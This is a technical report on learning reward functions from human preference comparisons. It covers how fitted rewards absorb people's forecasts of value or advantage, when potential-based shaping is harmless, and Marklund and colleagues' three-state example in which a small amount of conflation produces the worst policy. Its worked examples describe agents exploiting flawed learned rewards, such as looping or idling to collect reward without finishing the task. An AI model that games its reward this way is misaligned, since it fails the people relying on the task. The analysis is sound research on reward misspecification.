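Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens in any environment with finitely many states, under certain conditions. Let two one-step clips start in the same state $s_0$ and end in $s_1$ and $s_1'$. A person who judges by bootstrapped return chooses the first with probability

$$\text{logistic}\big(r(s_0) + V(s_1) - r(s_0) - V(s_1')\big) = \text{logistic}\big(V(s_1) - V(s_1')\big),$$

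and the reward model, whose two totals share the reward for the starting state, predicts

$$\text{logistic}\big(\hat r(s_1) - \hat r(s_1')\big).$$

The expected loss on a pair is lowest when the predicted probability equals the actual one. Setting r̂ = V achieves this for every pair at once, so any best fit must also match every probability. The logistic function gives different outputs for different inputs, so matching the probabilities requires r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₁′) = V(s₁) − V(s₁′). Summing these differences along a chain of comparisons shows that the same equation holds for any two states the chain connects, so the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant across those states.

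The proof assumes that people choose exactly as the bootstrapped return formula predicts, that data is unlimited, and that the reward model can give every state its own number. Each pair must compare single transitions from a shared state, and the comparisons must connect all the states. This last condition can easily fail. If the robot could only move left or right, with no option to stay or bump into a wall, the comparisons from cell 1 would link cells 0 and 2, and those from cell 2 would link cells 1 and 3, but no comparison would link the two groups. The learned reward would match the value function within each group, but the gap between the groups would be arbitrary.

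The values don't have to be correct. V can be any forecast that the person holds, so a mistaken forecast also turns into reward.

The result depends on whether the reward model's total includes the last state of the clip. In the proof it does, but in the main text of the same paper and in Van Roy's lecture notes, the partial return stops one state earlier. If the last state is left out and rewards depend only on states, both corridor clips have a total of r̂(1), so comparing them gives no information about r̂. Including the last state is a fair reading of the standard method, since Christiano and colleagues sum r̂ over every observation in the clip. If r̂ can also depend on the action, the last state isn't necessary. The model then learns that moving right from cell 1 earns 2 more than moving left, so the expected future reward becomes a reward for the move instead of for the cell it leads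 to.

### Longer segments

Real clips contain many steps, and a reward model of this kind usually can't match people's choices between longer clips exactly. Suppose the robot goes from cell 1 to cell 2 and back to cell 1 in one clip, and waits in cell 1 before moving to cell 2 in another. Both clips contain cell 1 twice and cell 2 once, so any r̂ that depends only on the cell gives them equal totals, and the model must predict 50%. Someone who judges by bootstrapped return has a 73% chance of preferring the clip that ends in cell 2, because they count a cell's value only when the clip ends there. The model can't reproduce this preference because r̂ gives a cell the same number wherever it appears.

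The fit therefore settles on a compromise, which Marklund and colleagues describe as a blend of reward and value. A longer corridor, with the goal still far away, shows how the blend depends on length. Compare two clips of T moves from the same cell, one going steadily right and the other steadily left. The robots finish 2T cells apart, so the person's two scores differ by 2T. Suppose the learned reward rises by b per cell. After t moves the robots are 2t cells apart, so the model's totals differ by b(2 + 4 + … + 2T) = bT(T + 1). Setting the two differences equal gives

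$$b = \frac{2}{T+1}.$$

With one move, b is 1, the full slope of the value function. With three moves it is 0.5, and with 24 moves it is 0.08. The correct slope is 0, because every cell on the way has the same reward. Other pairs give different slopes, as the clips with the detour and the wait show, but longer clips generally reduce the contribution of expected future reward to the fitted reward without eliminating it.

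The forecasts of future reward cancel when both clips have the same start and the same end, because the forecasts are then equal. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses complete runs for a similar reason. It notes that the preference models compared by Knox and colleagues are equivalent for full runs that begin and end in the same state, if the outcome of every action is certain. However, a single answer about a whole run gives little indication of which steps deserve the credit. Efficiency is another reason to use short clips. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame, and tried to use the shortest clips that people could judge efficiently.

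A learned reward can also come to resemble value when the comparisons depend only on reward within the clips. In simulated robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues replaced the human with a program that always chose the clip with more true reward. With 1,400 of the program's answers, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward may have been better shaped, because it gave positive reward to all behaviour that is typically followed by high reward. This may happen because the loss depends only on the total reward of each clip. If a run-up and a jump nearly always appear in the same clip, the answers determine their combined reward but hardly constrain how the network divides it between them.

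Marklund and Van Roy cite the section that reports this result as a sign that people's choices depend on anticipated reward. The result can't show that, because the answers at 1,400 comparisons came from the program, not from people. A better example from the same experiments is the racing game Enduro, where human judges tended to favour any progress towards passing other cars. It matters in practice whether the effect comes from fitting the model or from people's choices, because more varied clips can separate the run-up from the jump but can't stop people from looking ahead.

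### When people judge by regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, point out that the standard method fits people's choices with a function g that is summed over the steps of each clip. This g is the reward if people choose by partial return, but it is the optimal advantage if they choose by segment regret, because they then score a clip by the sum of its optimal advantages. The loss and the code are the same in both cases, and developers who assume partial return will call g a reward function either way.

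From cell 1 in the corridor, moving right has an advantage of 0 and moving left has an advantage of −2. A person who judges by regret therefore prefers moving right with probability logistic(2), the same 88% as before. In this example, regret and bootstrapped return predict the same answers for one-step clips from a shared start. If r̂ depends only on the state, the fitted r̂ is again the value function.

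The two accounts give different results when r̂ can depend on actions and the clips start in different places. For example, moving right is the best move available from both cell 0 and cell 2, so a person who judges by regret has no preference between the two moves. Their bootstrapped returns are −3 and −1, so a person who judges by bootstrapped return picks the move from cell 2 in 88% of comparisons. The table shows what the reward model learns for a move to the right from such comparisons, leaving aside the added constant.

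| Move right from | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Learned if people judge by regret | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learned if people judge by bootstrapped return | −3 | −2 | −1 |

When people judge clips by regret, a good move earns the same reward everywhere and staying or moving left earns less, whereas when they judge by bootstrapped return, a move earns more if the robot is already near the goal. Longer clips don't make the learned advantages less accurate, because a person who judges by regret adds up one number per step, as the reward model does.

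The workers in the delivery game fell between these two accounts. If the weights fitted to their answers also held for single moves, the standard method would learn r(s,a) + 0.94V(s′) − 0.53V(s) for a move from s to s′. This is the same as

$$0.53\,A(s,a) + 0.47\,r(s,a) + 0.41\,V(s').$$

About half of what the model learned would be advantage, but it would still give a sizeable reward just for being in a promising state. The calculation is only a rough guide, since most of the clips in that experiment were three moves long.

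### The degree of conflation

To study such blends, Marklund and colleagues define conflation for rewards that depend on the state. A learned reward conflates reward and value if there are numbers c > 0, k, and β greater than 0 and at most 1 such that

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

in every state. $V_*$ is the value under the best policy. In this definition, it counts reward relative to the best achievable average per step, which is 0 in the corridor. The weight β is the degree of conflation. At β = 1, the learned reward is the value function, up to scale and an added constant, and as β approaches 0 it approaches the true reward.

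The numbers c and k are there because, in a task that continues indefinitely, doubling every reward or adding 5 to each one doesn't change which policies are better. They don't make β ambiguous as long as $V_*$ is not a rescaled and shifted copy of r.

| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 (goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Value | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Equal mixture, β = 0.5 | −2 | −1.5 | −1 | 0 |
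| A learned reward on another scale | 10 | 11 | 12 | 17 |

Although the last row looks different from the others, we can find its β by comparing two gaps. Between cells 0 and 2, the true reward doesn't change and the value rises by 2, so in a mixture the gap is 2β. Between cell 2 and the goal, both rise by 1, so the gap is 1 for any β. The ratio of the first gap to the second is therefore 2β. In the last row, the gaps are 2 and 5, so 2β = 2/5 and β = 0.2. The equation then holds with c = 0.2 and k = −3.4.

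β is harder to apply to real reward models. If the learned reward for cell 1 were 11.5 instead of 11, no value of β would satisfy the equation, although the reward would still clearly favour cells nearer the goal. Marklund and colleagues accept that their definition is probably too restrictive for real settings, and use it for a case they can analyse exactly.

Even a small β can cause a large distortion, because values are often much larger in magnitude than rewards. In a corridor with the goal 1,000 steps away, values range from −1,000 to 0 and rewards from −1 to 0. With β = 0.01, the value term adds a difference of 10 between the far end and the goal, while the true reward adds only 0.99.

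### What comparisons cannot settle

The standard method would have gaps even if people did judge by partial return. Knox and colleagues examined these gaps in a 2022 paper by supposing that people choose according to a given preference model and judge every possible pair of equally long segments infinitely many times. The model is *identifiable* if these judgments always determine a reward function with the same best policies as the true one.

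Segment regret is provably identifiable. A segment has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal, so the segments that people rank highest reveal the best actions in each state. Partial return is not identifiable in general.

The clearest failure is the one seen in the delivery game, where comparisons between equally long clips can't reveal a constant added to the reward for every step. Christiano and colleagues shifted their learned rewards to an average of zero, partly because the data don't determine this constant. The choice of constant is harmless in a task that always lasts the same number of steps, but it matters when the agent can end the task early. Suppose the corridor robot switches off when it reaches the goal, and training happens to produce the values plus 2, which are −1, 0, 1 and 2. The robot then earns 2 once for arriving, but if it waits in cell 2 it earns 1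 at every step for as long as it stays there.

Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their tasks, replacing a robot's fall, for example, with a penalty. They said they did this because an ending reveals information about the task, but Knox and colleagues suspect that the missing constant partly explains why researchers so often fix the length of a task. Another solution is to let a finished run continue with steps that earn 0, and to include those steps in the clips. The 2023 paper tested this in 30 small grid worlds, using simulated choices based on regret. The added steps brought the highest learned advantage in each state closer to its correct value of 0, though not all the way. Comparing clips of different lengths would also help, because the constant would no longer cancel. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons between clips of every length can determine the reward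 completely if people choose by partial return.

The partial return of a clip may also not depend on the discount factor γ. The discounted partial return is $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, which for a one-step clip is just $r_0$. But γ can change which policy is best. A reward of 2 that arrives three steps from now is worth 1.46 at γ = 0.9 and 0.25 at γ = 0.5, so an agent choosing between it and an immediate reward of 1 should wait in the first case but not in the second. One-step clips are common for language models, where a whole reply counts as one action. Regret does not have this problem because the advantage of even a single action depends on γ.

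Partial return can also fail if people are too consistent. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking only if the win exceeds 10. People who always choose the clip with the higher partial return will prefer a win to the safe option, and the safe option to a loss, whether the win is 9 or 11. Their answers therefore give only the order of the outcomes, not their sizes. Inconsistent answers contain some information about size, since people make more mistakes when two clips have similar partial returns, but it may not be much. Under the logistic formula, about 12 people in 100,000 would choose the safe option over a win of 9, and about 2 in 100,000 would choose it over a win of 11.

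Conflation would remain even if a developer closed these gaps by fixing the constant, supplying the discount factor and collecting clips of every length. When people judge a clip partly by what they expect to happen after it, r̂ would still include that expected future reward.

### Why more data does not help

More comparisons reduce random error, but the estimate still converges to the wrong value. In the corridor, the correct gap between cells 2 and 0 is 0. With 100 comparisons between moving right and moving left from cell 1, the estimated gap would typically be within about 0.3 of 2. With 10,000, it would typically be within about 0.03 of 2.

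Testing the reward model on comparisons held back from training doesn't reveal the mistake either, because when the theorem's conditions hold, the learned reward predicts new answers as well as any model could. On the comparison from cell 1, its average loss is 0.37, compared with 0.69 for the true reward. A developer who chooses between reward models by their accuracy on such data would reject the correct one.

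Collecting new comparisons during training, as Christiano and colleagues did, is useful when the policy reaches unfamiliar situations. But suppose a robot has settled in cell 2, and a person compares a clip of it staying there with a clip of it moving to the goal. The person will prefer the move 73% of the time. A reward model that has learned the value function already predicts this rate, so the new comparison is no reason to change r̂.

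When the reward model can't match people's choices exactly, its errors depend on which pairs of clips people compare. Marklund and Van Roy give an example with two actions available in the same state, A with a reward of 0 and B with a reward of 0.5. Either action can lead to a promising state with a value of 1 or a poor one with a value of −1, and each clip's score is the action's reward plus the value of the state it leads to. If A leads to the promising state and B to the poor one, the scores are 1 and −0.5, and people choose A 82% of the time. If the outcomes are swapped, the scores are −1 and 1.5, and people choose A only 8% of the time. A model that gives each action a single reward has to fit the average of these choices. If A leads to the promising state in more than about 57% of the pairs, people choose A more often overall, and the model wrongly learns that A has the higher reward.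 Collecting ten times as many pairs in the same proportions wouldn't change this ranking.

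## Why rewarding progress is sometimes harmless

A reward model that has learned people's forecasts misrepresents what they want, but it may still train a good agent. People often know which situations lead to success, and a reward that reflects this knowledge guides the agent at every step instead of only at the end. Marklund and colleagues show that an agent rewarded for being in states people find promising will not always complete tasks much as a person would. In their three-state example, such an agent does as badly as possible. But one way of rewarding progress provably never changes the best policy, and if people judge clips by regret, the standard method learns a reward of this kind.

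### Rewarding the change in a score

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a general repair for rewards like the circling bicycle's, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state a score φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following amount to the reward for moving from s to s′:

$$\gamma\varphi(s') - \varphi(s),$$

where γ is the discount factor. The potential can be any guess about how promising a state is. In Klassen's bicycle example, it rises by 3 with each position on the way to the goal, so a backward move takes away the 3 that a forward move added.

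The additions cancel in the same way over any path. For a path through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, they sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\varphi(s_{t+1}) - \varphi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\varphi(s_T) - \varphi(s_0),$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, complete the argument for tasks that continue forever. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the term for the last state shrinks to nothing as the path gets longer. Only −φ(s₀) remains, and the agent has no control over where it starts. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking alone, including the ranking of policies that fall short of the best.

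With discounting, shaping can reward an agent for waiting without favoring waiting over other behavior. With γ = 0.9, an agent that stays in a state with a potential of −10 gains −9 + 10 = 1 at every step. Those gains have a discounted total of 10, the same total that shaping gives on every other infinite path from that state.

Without discounting, the proof needs every run to eventually end in a state with a potential of 0. If a robot's run can end at its dock or at the bottom of a staircase, both endings need the same potential, or the leftover term will add more reward for one than the other. A similar term remains when a designer cuts runs off after a fixed number of steps. Knox warns that people often overlook the method's assumptions.

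Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if a designer knows nothing about how actions change the state, no other kind of added reward is sure to preserve the best policies. Jenner and colleagues show that this still holds when the designer knows some moves are impossible, such as jumps between distant cells of a grid, as long as the agent might be able to choose among the remaining moves. If the environment is fully known, more changes are safe, and Skalse and colleagues characterise all of them. The basic idea is older than its name, since the course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Evan Porteus with a similar result in 1975.

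Potential-based shaping can reward instrumental goals without turning them into terminal ones. In one of the 1999 experiments that Klassen describes, an agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then go to a goal. The potential rose as the estimated remaining journey shrank, by about a fifth of the estimated total with each flag. If the agent could put a flag back, it would lose what it had gained for picking it up. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given these extra rewards makes the same updates as one that doesn't get them but starts with the potential included in its estimate of each action's return. The shaping therefore gives the learner a head start on the original task.

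### Value and advantage as rewards

Klassen notes that the optimal value function is an especially helpful potential. Setting φ = V* gives a shaped reward of

$$r(s,a) + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s),$$

which is the optimal advantage when actions have certain outcomes. In the four-cell corridor, with its values of −3, −2, −1 and 0, the robot earns 0 for moving right, −1 for staying and −2 for moving left. It no longer has to plan, because the best action in each cell is the one with the highest immediate reward.

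Using value itself as the reward has different consequences from rewarding progress, although the two look similar. The robot from the earlier example switches off at the goal and earns each cell's value plus 2. The table compares three ways it can get from cell 2 to the goal.

| Behaviour from cell 2 | True reward | Advantage as reward | Value plus 2 as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step to the goal | −1 | 0 | 2 |
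| Wait ten times, then step to the goal | −11 | −10 | 12 |
| Step left and back five times, then step to the goal | −11 | −10 | 7 |

The values in the advantage column are always one more than the true return, so they rank the three behaviours correctly. In the last column, the robot keeps the reward it collected in cell 2 when it leaves, so its total grows the longer it waits there.

Using value as a reward doesn't always lead to bad behavior. Without the added 2, every step outside the goal would give the robot a negative reward, so it would go straight to the goal. It would also go there if it could stay and keep collecting the highest reward in the corridor. The harm depends on whether an agent can stay in a promising state more easily than in a rewarding one, and the three-state example isolates this condition.

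### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

In a 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues examined how much harm it does to use advantages learned from regret-based choices as rewards. They did so partly to explain why a method that describes people's choices poorly works so well in practice.

If the advantages are exact, using them as rewards doesn't change which policies are optimal. The highest optimal advantage in every state is 0, so no policy can earn a positive return, and a policy can earn 0 by always taking an action with an advantage of 0. Those are the best actions under the true reward. The discount factor used in training doesn't matter either, because discounted zeros still add up to 0.

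Advantages also speed up learning. Knox and colleagues ran Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error algorithm, in 100 random grid worlds. The agent needed less experience with advantages as its reward than with the true reward, even when the advantages were estimates fitted to 100,000 simulated comparisons. The test somewhat favored advantages, since the researchers had tuned the algorithm's settings on learned advantages. But faster learning is also expected in theory, because an advantage already includes the long-term consequences of the action.

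A reward can resemble an advantage without having all its benefits. Knox's lectures give the example of a grid where a step towards the goal earns 0 and any other step earns −1. The best policy is still to head for the goal, but the return counts wrong moves instead of time. In the corridor, a robot starting in cell 1 takes four steps to finish whether it waits twice before setting off or first steps left. The true return is −4 and the total advantage is −2 in both cases, but under Knox's rule the return is −2 if it waits and −1 if it steps left. An agent that can't find the perfect policy would therefore be pushed towards some mistakes over others that are equally bad.

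### When loops earn reward

Learned advantages are never exact, and the most dangerous error is a constant added to all of them. Suppose training in the corridor adds 0.5 to every move before the goal, so that moving right earns 0.5, staying earns −0.5 and moving left earns −1.5. The robot still loses reward by waiting or by stepping right and back, so it goes to the goal. If training adds 1.5 instead, the three moves earn 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The robot now earns 0.5 per step by waiting and 1 per round by stepping right and back, so it never finishes.

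In the corridor, an error of up to 1 is harmless because the true penalty for a wasted step is 1. If the true penalty were 0.01 per step, an error of 0.02 would be enough to keep the robot from finishing. If the constant is too low instead, the agent is penalized too much for every step, and a large enough error will make it end the task by the quickest route available, even if that is a crash.

Knox and colleagues turned this into a prediction about *loops*, which are stretches of behaviour that start and end in the same state. In a task without discounting where the outcome of every action is certain, an agent that can find a loop with positive total reward will repeat it forever. If every loop has negative total reward, the agent will finish, because continuing forever would lower its total without limit. Using learned advantages as rewards should therefore hurt when loops have a positive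 total but the agent ought to finish, or a negative total but the agent ought to continue.

The researchers tested the prediction in 90 grids, none larger than five cells by two. In 60 of the grids the best policy was to finish, and in 30 it was to keep going forever. They simulated people who judge by regret, and varied the number of comparisons (10, 100 or 1,000), the length of the clips (one or two steps) and whether the simulated people made random errors. That gave 1,080 runs. In each run, they compared a policy trained on the learned advantages as rewards with a policy that doesn't depend on loops, which took the action with the highest learned advantage.

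The two policies performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the difference went in the predicted direction. In the other two, both policies were near-optimal. The prediction is probably right, as it follows almost directly from the arithmetic of loops. But the test is weaker evidence than 73 out of 75 would normally be, because the hypothesis came from a close analysis of 90 small grids, apparently the same ones used in the test. The 1,005 runs without a difference are only mildly reassuring, since a grid of ten cells or fewer has few loops to get wrong. Two policies can also perform equally because both are bad.

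Knox and colleagues tried two ways of correcting the constant. One was to shift the learned numbers in each state so that the highest became 0. In the 90 grids, this removed every difference between the two policies. They don't recommend it, because it can ruin a reward model when people judge by partial return. In the corridor, such a model would correctly learn −1 for every move before the goal. The shift would turn each −1 into 0, so the robot would earn the same whether or not it moved towards the goal.

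The other correction was to include steps that earn 0 after the end of a run, which tie the other learned numbers to a known 0. In the 30 grids where they tried this, policies trained on learned advantages did poorly without the extra steps. With them, the policies did significantly better at every amount of data except the smallest, 300 comparisons. The correction does not depend on whether people judge by regret or by partial return, but it is incomplete, and some learned rewards still favoured finishing or not finishing for no good reason. In a talk on the paper, Knox and colleagues said that learned advantages should not be used as rewards, but that the results were less bad than they had expected.

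### A test for learned rewards

These results suggest checking any learned reward, however people made their judgements, for cycles of states in which an agent can collect positive learned reward without earning any true reward. A capable agent has a reason to stay in such a cycle. The bicycle's reward fails this check, and so does the feedback people gave the cartoon dogs for walking through the garden.

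Jenner and colleagues make the test more exact by proving that an added reward is potential-based, with a bounded potential, only if its discounted total is the same for all infinite paths from the same state. Without discounting, the total learned reward around every loop must therefore equal the total true reward around it. Exact advantages meet this condition because the values they include cancel when the agent returns to its starting state.

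In the learned reward that the delivery workers' answers roughly imply, r + 0.94V(s′) − 0.53V(s), the two value terms only partly cancel around a loop, which leaves the true reward plus 0.41 times the value of every state visited. Cells next to a destination worth 50 have values of nearly 50. A van that drove back and forth between two such cells would lose 2 in true reward per round trip but gain about 38 in learned reward, while arriving would earn it about 24 only once. The vans in the experiment never did this, because their six-weight reward model couldn't represent the value of each cell. The figures are rough, but the gap is so wide that more exact weights would probably not close it, and a van trained with a reward model flexible enough to fit these choices move by move would learn not to deliver.

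Outside small grids, checking every loop is impossible, and an agent may never return to exactly the same state. When outcomes are random, Knox and colleagues replace the best loop with the highest long-run average of learned reward that any policy can achieve. Training an agent on r̂ is one way to look for that policy, but a person then has to judge whether the policy accomplishes anything. Nobody has yet explained what determines whether loops have positive or negative total reward under a learned advantage, so developers can't rely on predicting it beforehand.

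### When the environment changes

A reward can pass the test in one environment and fail in another. Suppose someone blocks the corridor between cells 1 and 2 and opens a passage so that moving left from cell 0 leads to the dock. A robot in cell 1 should now go left twice. But its old advantages still give 0 for moving right, into the barrier, and −2 and −1 for the two moves left, so the robot will push against the barrier forever. The simple test misses this fault because no loop has a positive total. The exact form detects it because each push earns 0 in learned reward and −1 in true reward.

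The learned advantage depends only on the state and the action, so it rewards moving right as if that still led to cell 2. If the learned reward also depended on where the robot ended up, the old values would still work as potentials. Pushing against the barrier would earn −1 + 0 = −1. Moving left would earn −2 and then +2, for a total of 0, so the robot would take the passage. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) makes the same point in general terms and calls the advantage a "heavily entangled" reward, because it scores each action by what was best in the training environment. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) likewise says that shaped rewards fail in new environments because the transitions no longer match.

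Fu and colleagues tested this with rewards learned from demonstrations by simulated experts. In small random environments with 16 states, a learned reward that could depend on the action was a shaped advantage. When they changed where the actions led, a policy trained on this reward did only slightly better than a random one. A learned reward that depended only on the state matched the true reward up to a constant, and a policy trained on it was optimal in the new environment.

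The same thing happened in harder tasks. In a maze where the way round a wall switched from the left side to the right, the action-dependent rewards encouraged the agent to take its old path, which was now blocked. Only the version of Fu and colleagues' method whose rewards depended on state alone reached the goal consistently. When they disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot, the robot trained with that version learned to turn and crawl with its hind legs. It scored 130, compared with 316 for a robot trained on the true reward. A policy copied from the intact robot didn't move forward at all.

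A state-only reward worked here because Fu and colleagues also fitted a separate potential function, which absorbed the expert's foresight. The standard method for learning from comparisons has no such term, so its reward would still include people's foresight even if it depended only on the state.

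## How a small amount of conflation can produce the worst policy

A reward model that has learned only value is an extreme case. More often, the learned reward will be mostly true reward with some value mixed in, but even a small amount of value can do great harm. Marklund and colleagues constructed a three-state environment in which the trained agent behaves perfectly up to a certain degree of conflation, then switches to the policy with the lowest true reward available just beyond it.

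### Three states

The agent spends most of its time in a *common state*, which has a reward of 0. The *instrumental goal* has a reward of −1, and the *terminal goal* has a large reward, M. At each step the agent can move or stay, and it can stay in the common state or at the instrumental goal indefinitely. Moving from the common state takes it to the instrumental goal with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves it where it is, so getting out takes 1/ε steps on average. Moving from the instrumental goal always leads to the terminal goal. From there, the agent returns to the common state whichever action it chooses.

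The person wants the highest average reward per step, and the best policy is always to move. One round then takes 1/ε steps in the common state and one step at each goal, and it earns M − 1. The best average is therefore

$$r_* = \frac{M-1}{1/\varepsilon + 2} = \frac{\varepsilon(M-1)}{1+2\varepsilon}.$$

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the example with M = 20 and ε = 1/15 but give only general formulas, so the figures below are this report's own calculations. A round takes 17 steps and earns 19, so the best average reward per step is 19/17, or about 1.12. The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, earning −1 at every step. No policy can do worse, because no state has a lower reward.

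In a task that never ends, the value of a state is the sum of the differences between each later reward and the best average reward. An agent at the instrumental goal has avoided a 15-step wait, during which it would forgo 1.12 in reward per step, so the instrumental goal is worth about 16.8 more than the common state. The terminal goal is worth another 2.1, because an agent there has already taken the penalty of 1 and is one step further on.

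| State | True reward | Value, relative to the common state | Share of time under the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 15/17 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 16.8 | 1/17 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 18.9 | 1/17 |

The instrumental goal has the lowest reward of the three, but its value is almost as high as that of the terminal goal.

### Where the best policy changes

With a degree of conflation β, the learned reward of each state is (1 − β) times its reward plus β times its value. The learned reward is then 0 for the common state, about −1 + 17.8β for the instrumental goal and about 20 − 1.1β for the terminal goal. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal collects that goal's learned reward at every step, while an agent that always moves collects the learned rewards of both goals once every 17 steps.

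| β | Average learned reward for always moving | Average learned reward for staying at the instrumental goal | Average true reward of the policy that training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.12 | −1.00 | 1.12 |
| 0.12 | 1.24 | 1.13 | 1.12 |
| 0.13 | 1.24 | 1.31 | −1 |
| 1 | 2.10 | 16.76 | −1 |

The two policies earn the same learned reward when β is about 0.126. Below that, the agent follows the best policy and the conflation costs nothing. Above it, the agent follows the worst policy. Staying wins for any M and ε when

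$$\beta > \frac{(1+2\varepsilon)(1+\varepsilon+\varepsilon M)}{M(1+\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2)+2\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2}.$$

For large M and small ε, the right-hand side is close to 1/M + ε. With M = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, it is about 0.002, so a learned reward that is 99.7% true reward would still produce the worst policy.

The threshold becomes this small only if the terminal goal is both very rewarding and very hard to reach. With M = 20, the threshold stays above 0.05 however small ε is, and with ε = 1/15, it stays above 0.07 however large M is. In a 2025 talk, Infanger also drew the example with M = 3 and ε = 1/5, which gives a threshold of 0.61, so value would have to make up more than half of the learned reward.

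### The two theorems

The first theorem of Marklund and colleagues generalizes this result within the three-state environment. For any minimum degree of conflation above zero, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that is optimal for a reward with at least that much conflation has a true average of −1. In the proof, it is enough for ε to be less than a third of the minimum degree and for M to exceed 9 divided by the square of the minimum degree. For a minimum of 1%, that means ε below 0.0033 and M above 90,000. This bound on M is much higher than necessary, since with ε = 0.003, 1% conflation is already enough once M passes about 144.

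For a given degree of conflation, the theorem shows that there are versions of the environment where it produces the worst policy. It doesn't imply that 1% conflation does so in every version, and with M = 20 and ε = 1/15 even 12% did no harm. The paper's informal illustration also holds only when ε is small enough. In it, the instrumental goal has a learned reward of M/20, the other rewards are correct, and the agent stays at the instrumental goal when ε is small. This requires ε to be below 1/19, so at the 1/15 used in the paper's diagram, the agent would still go on to the terminal goal.

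Another theorem in the paper, its third, connects the example to reward learning. As the earlier result on fitting showed, people who judge single steps by bootstrapped return can produce a learned reward equal to value, which means β = 1. The comparisons can link all three states here, because an agent in the common state may remain there or reach the instrumental goal, and an agent at the instrumental goal may stay or go on. If people's forecasts are correct, the policy trained on this reward has a true average of −1 whenever

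$$M > \frac{1+\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2}{1-\varepsilon^2}.$$

With ε = 1/15, the learned reward fails for any M above about 1.08. The terminal goal is worth pursuing only if M is above 1, so the learned reward fails in almost every version of the task that is worth doing. The terminal goal doesn't have to be especially rare either. With ε = 0.5, the learned reward fails for any M above 2.33.

The people in this theorem are right about what the agent should do. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, 89% of the time they prefer a clip of the agent moving on from the instrumental goal to a clip of it staying there. The reward model predicts this preference correctly because it gives the terminal goal a higher reward. The policy still keeps the agent at the instrumental goal, because moving on also means a long wait in the common state, where the learned reward is much lower.

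### The triangle of policies

Marklund and colleagues explain the sudden change with a picture. In the long run, every policy spends some share of its time in each of the three states. The shares add up to 1, so each policy corresponds to a point in an equilateral triangle. Each corner represents spending all the time in one state.

An agent can't reach most of this triangle, because it can never spend more than 1/17 of its time at the terminal goal. The available policies fill a much flatter triangle along the bottom edge. Two of its corners represent staying forever in the common state or at the instrumental goal. The third, only slightly above the bottom edge, represents the best policy.

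A policy's average reward is the sum of each state's reward times the share of time the policy spends there. In the picture, a reward function is therefore an arrow, and training selects the available point farthest in the arrow's direction. In a triangle, that point is a corner unless the arrow is exactly perpendicular to an edge. Turning the arrow a little usually doesn't change the selected policy, but when the arrow crosses the perpendicular to an edge, the selected policy jumps from one end of that edge to the other.

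The edge from the best policy to the instrumental goal is nearly horizontal because the available triangle is so flat, so its perpendicular points almost straight up. The arrow for the true reward also points almost straight up, because M is much larger than the other rewards. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, these two directions are less than 6 degrees apart, while the arrow for value leans 54 degrees from the vertical towards the instrumental goal. Mixing a little value into the reward is therefore enough to turn its arrow past the perpendicular, where the instrumental goal scores higher than the best policy. With M = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, a turn of a tenth of a degree would be enough.

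The same geometry applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions, although the triangle becomes a many-sided solid in more dimensions. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use this geometry to explain why training on an imperfect reward can suddenly make behaviour worse. They likewise find that the policy "snaps to a different endpoint" when the angle between the true and learned rewards exceeds a critical size.

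### Reward errors matter where the agent goes

The harm a reward error does depends on both its size and how often the agent visits the state where it occurs. An error in a state that the agent rarely visits has little effect on its average reward. We can work out the harm from how often each policy visits each state.

Let $d_*(s)$ be the share of time that the best policy spends in state $s$, and $\hat d(s)$ the share for the trained policy. Let $e(s) = \hat r(s) - r(s)$ be the error in the learned reward, on the scale where it is exactly the mixture of reward and value. The policy loss is the true average of the best policy minus that of the trained policy:

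$$\text{policy loss} = \sum_s d_*(s)\,r(s) - \sum_s \hat d(s)\,r(s).$$

Replacing $r$ with $\hat r - e$ and collecting terms gives

$$\text{policy loss} = \sum_s \big[\hat d(s) - d_*(s)\big]\,e(s) \;-\; \Big[\sum_s \hat d(s)\,\hat r(s) - \sum_s d_*(s)\,\hat r(s)\Big].$$

The last bracket is how much more learned reward the trained policy gets than the best policy does. It can't be negative, because the trained policy maximizes learned reward. So the policy loss is at most the first sum, which weights the error in each state by how much more often the trained policy visits that state than the best policy does.

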